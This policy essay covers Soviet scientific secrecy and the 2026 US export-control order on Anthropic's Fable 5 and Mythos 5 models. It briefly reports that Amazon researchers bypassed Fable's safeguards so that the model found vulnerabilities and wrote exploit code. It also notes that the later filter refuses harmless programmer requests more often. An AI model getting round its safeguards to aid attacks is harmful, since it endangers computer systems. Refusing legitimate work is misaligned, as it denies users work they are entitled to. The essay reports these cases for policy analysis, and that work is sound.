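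Publishing required permission too. The censorship agency, Glavlit, issued lists of forbidden subjects, which had grown to 183 pages by 1987. The lists were secret, so people who had never seen them tended to assume that more was forbidden than actually was. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) quotes the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak, who recalled that officials opened all letters to and from abroad. Scientists needed special permission to attend an international conference and had to get the full text of their talks approved. In the late 1940s the security police investigated one professor at length because an American reader had written to him about a paper.

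Soviet libraries put much of their foreign literature in closed collections. At Leningrad's largest library, 97 to 99 percent of what went into the closed collection from the 1950s on was foreign. Readers needed a written application from the head of their institution, and in the 1980s only about 1 percent of readers in the Academy of Sciences' libraries had access, according to Siddiqi. The closed collections also held fiction, philosophy and religious books, so these figures do not show how much foreign science was out of reach.

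Controls were strictest in defence institutes, especially those in the "closed cities", which outsiders could not enter freely. The head of the First Department there in effect helped run the institute.

Scholars sometimes resisted the secrecy checks. Bukharin's *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* describes how the Academy's institutes in the humanities and social sciences won the right to decide for themselves which works needed checking. Parts of the secrecy system have outlived the Soviet Union. T-invariant's *Don’t leave room 663* (2025) reported that Moscow State University had issued a new directive on checking its staff's publications and speeches for state secrets.

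### Computers built in secret

In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who directed the Academy's computing institute in Moscow, told his staff that Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind American computing. According to *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001), the government had already responded to this lag in January with a secret decree that started two separate projects to build a large, fast computer. Lavrent'ev's institute ran one, which produced the BESM, and a design bureau in the Ministry of Machine-Building and Instrument Construction ran the other, which produced the STRELA.

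Only the first to finish would go into serial production, so the two sides had little reason to share technical details. As late as 1955 an engineer at the Academy's institute complained that his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the ministry's. Each Soviet team probably had to solve problems that the other had already solved, though rival projects are not wasteful in themselves, and the United States had many more of them.

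Secrecy also hindered teaching. In 1949 Fedor Maiorov, who headed a university department of computing machines in Moscow, submitted what would have been the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers. Although he had used only published sources and left out Soviet designs, the censorship agency Glavlit refused to let it appear. After two years Maiorov appealed to the Communist Party's Central Committee, and the ministry agreed to publication only as a classified book. This is the clearest example of harm caused by secrecy alone, because the book was not held up by a lack of money or equipment.

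In 1954 the Academy asked to announce the BESM in the press. The ministry objected, and the Party sided with it. Gerovitch suspects that ministry officials were using secrecy at least partly to hold back a competitor. Dmitrii Panov, the deputy director of the Academy's institute, argued that nobody abroad would believe the Soviet Union had no computers, but he had to make this argument in a classified report. The government let a Soviet delegation describe the BESM at a conference in West Germany in October 1955, before it told the Soviet press.

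By then the military was using nearly all the machines. A commission set up in 1955 recommended that at least 20 percent of the time on the Academy's computers go to unclassified science, but its members were all leading defence researchers and mostly ignored their own recommendation. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko remembered that nuclear scientists had the BESM by day and rocket designers had it by night, which left perhaps five minutes for the astronomers. The astronomers needed more computers or a government that gave astronomy higher priority, and declassifying the machine would not have given them more time on it.

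### Kitov's plan for a shared network

Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and deputy head of the Defence Ministry's first computing centre, wanted the military to share its computers. In January 1959 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing to manage the economy with computers. He then drew up a plan, known as the Red Book, for a national network of computer centres that would do economic calculations in peacetime and switch to military ones in wartime.

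A commission under Marshal Konstantin Rokossovsky rejected Kitov's proposal. In an interview quoted by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Kitov recalled the commission's view that "it was not permissible to mix military and civil tasks". But he also said that his report had seriously criticised the way the country used its computers, which displeased his audience of about two dozen, mostly generals. In a memoir published by the museum, a colleague wrote that much of the criticism was aimed at the Defence Ministry itself. In 1960 the Party expelled Kitov and he lost his post. The generals may have wanted to protect secrets, but they were also punishing Kitov for his criticism.

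The military's later reasons had even less to do with secrecy. In the mid-1960s a group of economists asked the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. According to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009), the ministry replied that it already got all the money it asked for, and added, "If we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." Civilian officials also resisted, delaying the scheme with repeated reviews, because computerised planning threatened their power.

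In *Why the Soviet Internet Failed* (2009), Benjamin Peters attributes the failure partly to unregulated competition and infighting over resources. His later book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, contrasts this with the well-managed subsidies behind the ARPANET. The two networks also had very different aims, since the ARPANET began as a way for research groups to share computers, while Soviet planners wanted to run a whole economy, which would have been extremely hard even with the military's full cooperation.

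### Copying the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. Soviet factories and ministries were starting to automate their work and needed common standards, but the country had only one series of machines with even roughly similar designs, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. By 1967 Soviet leaders had accepted that earlier efforts to speed up computer production had failed and that the gap with the West was growing. In a University of Maryland thesis, Cappiello describes their choice as struggling on with their own designs or buying technology from abroad.

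The Soviet Union decided to build its own version of the IBM family, called the Unified System or Ryad, but it is unclear exactly when. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Academy official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, although the official history dated it to December 1969, when the Soviet Union signed an agreement with five East European countries. The CIA also dated the final decision to 1969 but thought that work on some models had started earlier. V. K. Levin, one of the project's leaders, likewise recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that engineers were already working on three models in 1967 and 1968, with target speeds of 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 operations a second.

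*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey by Western specialists, called the result "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's machines, backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable importance. The copying was meant to end the proliferation of incompatible designs, to which secrecy had probably contributed, since teams could not easily build on one another's work. But incompatibility could also arise without secrecy. IBM's earlier machines had often been incompatible with each other, which was one reason for the System/360.

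### Studies of scientific isolation

The best measurements of how isolation affects scientists come from the First World War. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the scientific split between the Allies and the Central Powers, which continued after the war because Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. It uses papers published in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930 and lists of the world's university scientists.

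The share of citations going to recent work from the other camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of domestic work. Citations of prewar foreign research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists probably had not seen the newer work and were not just refusing to cite the enemy.

Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from the other camp with those in fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended on foreign work more than American biologists had. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Losing access to the most cited 1 percent of research reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3 or 5 percent. The number of papers fell most among the most productive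 scientists.

The results held when the study allowed for separate trends in each field within each camp and left out chemists, who had done the most weapons work. These checks addressed the possibility that the war had hurt some fields more than others for different reasons. The study also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers.

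The 30 percent figure cannot be applied directly to the Soviet Union. The wartime break was sudden, whereas Soviet scientists had decades to build their own schools. Soviet computer specialists were also less cut off than the wartime biochemists. Gerovitch found that in the early 1950s Russian translations of Western books and papers on computing mostly appeared within two years of the originals, and a Soviet journal had published an outline of the stored-program computer in 1949. The study also does not measure secrecy between institutes in the same country. Gross's work on American patent secrecy orders comes closer to measuring that, but it concerns inventors in a market economy.

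Soviet and American mathematicians concentrated on different fields. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, yet in the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations, but only 0.06 on statistics, for every American one. Isolation helped these differences last, but it did not create all of them. Borjas and Doran also attribute them to influential teachers such as Andrey Kolmogorov and to the shortage of money for fields that needed equipment. A mathematician at Bell Laboratories told them that statistics was politically dangerous because it meant massaging sensitive data.

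After the Soviet collapse, more than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated. Borjas and Doran compared Americans in fields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong with Americans in other fields. Americans whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' became less productive and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much.

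The study measures what happened to Americans when the barrier came down, not how much the barrier had harmed the Soviets, so it doesn't show that isolation did mathematics little harm. The number of papers also depends on how many jobs and journal pages there are. The émigrés' students published more than other students at the same universities, so some valuable knowledge had probably been kept from crossing the border.

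### Successes under secrecy

Soviet scientists did first-rate work under secrecy. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first satellite in 1957, and its mathematicians were among the best in the world.

Money is one explanation for the success of Soviet science, and Gerovitch cites the historian Loren Graham's conclusion that it seems to have mattered more than freedom. The committees in charge of nuclear weapons, missiles and air defence could take people and materials from any part of the economy. By the end of 1948 the atomic programme directly employed 55,000 people, not counting construction workers, and had contracts with more than 100 institutions. The security police also played a large role in the programme, which Dagger and Cloak's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945-70* (2007) attributes partly to their resources and effective managers. Espionage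 also helped.

Another historian, David Holloway, has argued that closed laboratories were "islands of intellectual autonomy", where scientists could talk more freely than people outside. If so, secrecy might do limited damage to a project whose experts all work in the same closed laboratory. A bomb or a rocket also has one customer, which already knows what it is getting. But much of the value of computers comes from uses their designers never thought of, and people without access to a machine cannot discover those uses.

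Mathematicians needed little equipment, so shortages hurt them less. But their record also somewhat supports the case for openness. Polyak called 1955 to 1970 the "golden age" of Soviet mathematics, and the controls were least oppressive in those years.

### How much of the lag secrecy explains

Lavrent'ev estimated a lag of 10 to 15 years only months after the government had started its two large computer projects, so the secrecy around those projects cannot have caused the lag. Secrecy was at its worst before the mid-1950s, yet the gap was still growing in 1967, long after the government had admitted to having computers. The timing is not conclusive, because much military work remained secret, but it suggests that other causes were more important.

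Ideology explains part of the early lag. In the early 1950s the Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the American science of control and communication, as a pseudo-science that treated people like machines. Computer specialists protected themselves by presenting the computer as a giant calculator, and so avoided using it in biology and the social sciences. By 1961, however, the Party had endorsed cybernetics, and newspapers were calling computers "machines of communism".

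The shortage of machines lasted longer. A secret Soviet report in 1952 listed three large digital computers under construction in the Soviet Union, while the United States had 11 working and 10 more being built. Lithuania had nine computers in 1968. The institute that was supposed to design the computerised economy got its first computer, a slow and unreliable one, in 1967 and had to install it in a local school. Openness would not have produced better components or more factories. Western embargoes also made it harder to buy what Soviet industry could not make.

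American computing also began with secret military work, but companies were free to sell computers to banks, airlines and factories. Soviet planners decided who got a machine, and they put defence first. Secrecy made this worse by keeping designs, textbooks and even the existence of the computers from people who might have found other uses for them. It was probably only a small reason why the Soviet Union built so few good computers, but a larger reason why civilians were so slow to learn what to do with them.

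## Applying export rules to AI models and the people who build them

Soviet officials could restrict computing by controlling physical access to computers, but people all over the world can use an AI model that stays in a guarded American data centre. Export rules cover things that leave the country or pass to a foreigner, so it is unclear what, if anything, a company exports when a foreigner uses its model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated such use as an export and ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence for it. The department lifted the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

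### What the rules could reach

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic keeps its weights on its servers and never gives them to customers, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect the company's own foreign employees.

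The deemed-export rule covers the source code engineers write to train a model, and what they know about training can count as technology. But in June 2026 the control list had no working entry for AI models, so an engineer could probably explain most of a company's training methods to a foreign colleague without a licence.

A model's answers are harder to classify. An answer that explained how to build a listed fermenter might be controlled technology, if the information was not already public. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that companies have to judge this case by case. The risk is greatest inside the laboratory, where employees test whether unreleased models can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A foreign employee who runs such a test may receive controlled information that did not exist until the model wrote it.

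### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put some model weights on the control list for the first time but exempted openly published weights. The practical reason, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain a model once copies have spread around the world. The exemption had the awkward result that a company would have needed licences if it guarded its weights, but not if it gave them to everybody, including foreign armies.

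The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". When officials became worried about Anthropic's models a year later, they had no general rule on AI models to apply and used a letter addressed to one company instead.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted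 to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The report reached the government, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

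A letter of this kind requires one company to get a licence for a particular export, and takes effect without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This one was far broader. According to the text that Bloomberg (2026) obtained, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model to any destination, or to release it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The company's foreign employees in the United States also lost access. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

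Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, Americans included.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Rozenshtein's summary of a fuller account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's leading AI adviser, Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the company refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But Sacks wrote that the administration wanted the safety problem fixed and Fable back on general release as soon as possible, according to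 InfoQ (2026).

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, known flaws. It said that no tester had found a universal method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also argued that no company could make a model impossible to trick, so recalling models over a single narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if applied to every company. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

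The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Given these results, the letter would have failed the Corson panel's test of foreign supply.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government had a better argument about future risks. If researchers could get past the safeguards within days of the release, officials could reasonably worry that somebody else would find a more dangerous method. That is a reason for more testing, but it is hard to see why it required cutting off Canadian law firms.

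### Partial relief, then release

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The controls on Fable stayed in place. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could choose who used it. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

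Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. The company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests from programmers more often. It also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models, to report serious bypasses quickly and to set aside computing power for government research.

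Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). That gives other companies no standard to follow. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress had asked what criteria Commerce would use to lift the controls, who in the administration would decide, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models in the same way (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

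The order was effective as pressure, since Anthropic changed its safeguards and made its promises within three weeks. Its legal basis was much weaker.

### The two authorities

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The other, in the EAR, lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

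Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds some public basis for the fear about foreign intelligence, given what was known about the models' hacking abilities. But the firm knew of no precedent for using that fear to require licences for every foreigner in the world. Commerce might answer that a Russian officer can pose as a customer from anywhere. But Lutnick did not explain in his letter which military uses he had in mind, so it is hard to judge whether a narrower order would have worked. The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had carried out the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology.

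There was also some doubt about what the controlled item was. Under the EAR, technology has to be for some other item, and Lutnick named none. The definition mentions "models" as one form technology can take, but Mayer Brown points out that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant AI models of this kind.

### Whether using a model releases it

For foreigners inside the United States, the order depended on the word "release". Under Commerce's 2016 definition, access counts as a release only if it reveals controlled technology or source code. A Fable user types a question and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights, the architecture or the code. Applying the definition, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this as releasing the model.

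Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers should not count as a release just because someone could laboriously copy its abilities from them.

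This comparison helps only with users inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export, so companies need a different argument for serving a customer in Toronto or Paris. The Commerce Department had provided one in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the users received no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown writes that companies widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026.

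In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power. The vote is weak evidence of this, because only one chamber passed the bill and legislators sometimes pass a bill merely to remove doubt about existing law.

Rozenshtein offers Commerce another argument. If some of Fable's answers would help a person develop a controlled cyber tool, those answers might count as technology, and a user plainly does receive them. But Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers. To defend a complete ban with this argument, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

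### Published software and sanctions law

The EAR do not cover software that its owner has published, which gave Anthropic "a plausible out", according to the Harvard Law Review. The exclusion fits openly published weights much better than it fits Anthropic's models, because anyone could use Fable but nobody could take a copy, and Mythos had gone only to selected partners. Still, the exclusion creates a problem for Commerce. If using Fable amounts to receiving it, Anthropic had already released it to hundreds of millions of people, which makes it look published; otherwise, there was no release to control.

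The Treasury already uses sanctions law to keep some cloud services from Russia. Its power to do the same with AI models may be limited, because Congress has barred the president from using sanctions to restrict "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. Commerce also could not simply apply the Treasury's broader reading to export controls, because sanctions and export controls rest on different statutes.

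### The customer's lawsuit

Anthropic complied with the order without suing. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion also raised the point about informational materials.

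Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the suit had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question. The encryption cases had also ended without a binding decision on licensing, after Commerce changed its rules. A company that challenges a future letter may not get a ruling either, because the department can lift a control whenever it seems likely to lose.

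### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which was supposed to settle how the government would deal with new models. Under the order, a company may let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before the company's trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Officials use a classified testing process to decide which models qualify. AI companies could therefore have the same trouble as some exporters in 1982, who had to comply with a partly secret Militarily Critical Technologies List.

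The order provides that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This did not stop Lutnick, because he relied on the 2018 Act instead. The limit Congress wrote into the Computer Security Act of 1987 likewise did not prevent action under other legal authority.

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, instead of holding the open launch it had planned. The administration cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can hardly regard such requests as voluntary after what happened to Anthropic. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight has a strong incentive to agree, even without receiving a letter itself, though OpenAI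 may have had its own reasons for caution.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but had not published it by 13 October. On that date, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework and whether companies may share models with foreign governments.

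In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacks both a trusted way to evaluate models and proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The second letter supports this criticism. Its list of approved users was milder than a worldwide shutdown, and Commerce arrived at it only after two weeks of negotiation.

### The rule on remote computing

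On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued a rule on Chinese companies renting powerful American chips in other countries' data centres. The law firm Wiley explains it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

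The rule narrows but does not withdraw the earlier advice that cloud computing is not an export. The new licence requirement applies to the chips, which are physically shipped abroad. A Fable customer receives neither chips nor a large block of computing power to use as they please, so the rule does not settle whether using a model is an export. Commerce's lawyers could cite it to show that the department no longer considers remote services outside its authority. An AI company could reply that the department has regulated those services only by controlling the hardware.

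### Vetting or excluding foreign staff

The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, although nobody had accused any of them of wrongdoing. According to a report in The Information that Just Security cites, officials had earlier discussed barring foreign employees of American laboratories from the most advanced models, but companies' objections kept the idea out of Executive Order 14409.

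Exclusion is simple to administer and does not depend on an investigator spotting which employee is under pressure from a foreign government. But Rozenshtein points out that a ban may remove the people a company needs to repair the fault that worries officials. It would also remove a large part of the industry's workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The Institute for Progress' *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025) adds that immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI start-ups. These figures overstate the effect of an export rule, because many of these people are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the rule does not cover.

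A presidential memorandum issued a week before the letter pointed the other way. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security proposes that laboratories build such vetting into a technology control plan, a written procedure that defence contractors and universities have long used to decide who may see controlled technology. The checks would become stricter as an employee's access grew:

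| Access | Proposed check |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary work | Immigration status and a search of the government's restricted-party lists |
| Using unreleased models, or testing them for help with weapons or cyberattacks | A review of foreign contacts, such as regular travel and continuing business ties |
| Ability to move raw weights or turn off safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from those for security clearances, and continuous checks |

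The plan would also have laboratories record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Logging which files employees open is not enough when a model can produce controlled information on demand.

Vetting would not remove the need for licences. The EAR let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of foreign-trained elite researchers. The ITAR are stricter, since the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore accepts that laboratories may have to keep some employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons information. The Quincy Institute takes a similar position on research generally, opposing exclusion by nationality but supporting tighter controls in clearly defined sensitive areas.

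The proposal resembles the wider test of loyalty that Norman Augustine's committee recommended in 2007, and its result would be just as hard for a researcher to predict or contest. California law can also discourage companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee about the inquiry and let them request the report. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive evidence and send the laboratory only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state rules for a few defined jobs.

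Either change would make vetting easier, but an employee could then lose a job over evidence they had never seen, much as William Greene did in 1953. Vetting is still the better policy, since it lets most foreign researchers keep working and focuses on the few who could steal the model weights. It would be fairer if employees could respond to at least an outline of the allegations against them before a company acted on the government's advice.

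## Testing the fundamental-research bargain on a private AI laboratory

The June 2026 order restricted two finished models, but officials may also want to restrict the research behind such models. Under the fundamental-research bargain of 1985, the government would either classify that research or leave it alone. A frontier AI laboratory meets few of the conditions behind this rule. Reagan's officials wrote it for professors who spent federal money and meant to publish, and whose work was usually years away from a weapon. The officials also took for granted that the government could classify the work if it had to.

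### Money, setting, publication and distance from use

The directive's ban on other restrictions covers only federally funded research, and frontier laboratories depend mainly on private money. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) puts private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024. The government also buys from the laboratories. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). But buying a model does not make the research behind it federally funded, just as military orders for transistors did not turn Bell's discovery into federal research.

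NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, promotes partnerships for research that the private sector "cannot undertake alone", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. NSDD-189 would protect research contracted through such a partnership if federal money paid for it and scientists ordinarily publish results of that kind. The directive's ban on restrictions doesn't cover the rest of a laboratory's work, which officials may restrict in any way the law allows.

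The directive refers to "colleges, universities, and laboratories", so its wording does not exclude a company that takes federal money. The evidence behind the policy is harder to apply to such a company. Corson's panel defended openness partly because universities had contributed very little to the Soviet Union's gains. It worried much more about production know-how, and AI companies hold its modern counterpart. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) finds that a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise in advanced AI while the government tries to catch up. The panel's finding about universities therefore gives no reason to think that an open AI company would be equally harmless. The panel did not want looser rules for industry either. The National Academy of Sciences recommended that export controls, where they could work at all, apply equally to scientific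 communication from universities and companies.

Whether a laboratory intends to publish depends on the project. Under the 2016 export rules, a company that intends to publish a result, and is free to do so, gets the same exclusion as a university. A paper on how to detect deception in AI models would probably qualify, but the method for training the company's next model would not, because the company intends to keep it secret.

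Companies disclose little about this proprietary work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes a curve of the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before the company trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan was responding to a similar curve that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had published a month earlier, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Each curve shows how much a company's models have improved but not how the company improved them.

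In 1985 openness posed little security risk because most academic science was a long way from use. Corson's panel thought the military benefits of basic research might take 10 or 20 years to appear. AI research reaches products much faster. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a median gap of 49 days between a leading laboratory's frontier releases in 2026, compared with about two releases a year previously.

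The models are also improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities have risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured models by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that they complete half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures make it hard to argue that a foreign army would have to wait decades for a military benefit, though none of them measures military benefit.

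### What the government can classify

*Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), the executive order that now governs classification, sets four conditions, all of which must hold. Three of them require that an authorised official make the decision, that the subject fall into one of eight categories, and that the official be able to describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause. An official could probably meet these three for a model that finds flaws in software, because the categories include the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.

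The remaining condition is that the information is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control ..." the government. A training method that Anthropic's employees invent with Anthropic's money fits none of these descriptions. An official therefore cannot classify it under the order, however dangerous it might be.

The government can still classify some information about private models. If its own scientists test a model and write a report, it can classify the report, though the model stays unclassified. If the Pentagon pays a laboratory to adapt a model for hunting submarines, the government can classify the results because the laboratory produced them for it. The partnerships under NSPM-11 could increase the amount of research the government can classify.

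Buntz (2026) reported in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that the administration's plans could also extend to the ownership of AI companies. But a shareholder does not ordinarily own a company's technical secrets, so a minority stake would probably not give the government ownership of them.

The word "control" is harder to define. For a few days in June 2026, Commerce officials decided who could use Mythos 5, and a government lawyer might argue that this put the model under federal control. But if the power to regulate a product counted as control, the government would control every product that needs an export licence, and the condition would exclude very little.

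Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes information about them secret even when private people produce it. The government has rarely used this power against companies. The Federation of American Scientists once described a single case as the only one, then corrected itself after former and serving officials recalled at least two more. One involved laser isotope separation, and the other involved laser fusion research at a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s.

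*AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, argues that the Atomic Energy Act could also apply to AI. If a model explained how to build a nuclear bomb, its answer might be secret by law even if the model had pieced it together from public sources, as Howard Morland did for *The Progressive*. The weights of an openly published model might also be secret if anyone could extract the same information from them. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers instead. The Act gives the government power only over nuclear information, so it does not help an official who is worried about training methods or about a model that breaks into computers.

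For those, officials can use contracts, export rules and any new law Congress might pass. A contract can require secrecy, but only for the work it covers. Giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology under the export rules, according to the Harvard Law Review, but the government has dropped the entry that would have put weights on the control list. The rules also do not cover anything a company has published. A laboratory that needed licences to discuss a method with its Chinese employees could therefore avoid them by publishing the method, which would defeat the officials' purpose.

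Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently has authority to classify private AI research. They find the Defense Production Act, which an earlier executive order on AI had invoked, a poor fit because Congress passed it to secure supplies for defence, not to keep information secret. They also expect courts to require clear authorization from Congress on a question of such economic importance. If they are right, the government cannot use classification, the only form of control the bargain permits, for most of what a frontier laboratory does.

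### Secrecy imposed by the company

NSDD-189 limits the restrictions that the government may place on researchers, but not those imposed by employers, because university scientists in 1985 rarely had an employer that forbade them to publish. At a frontier laboratory, the company imposes most of the secrecy.

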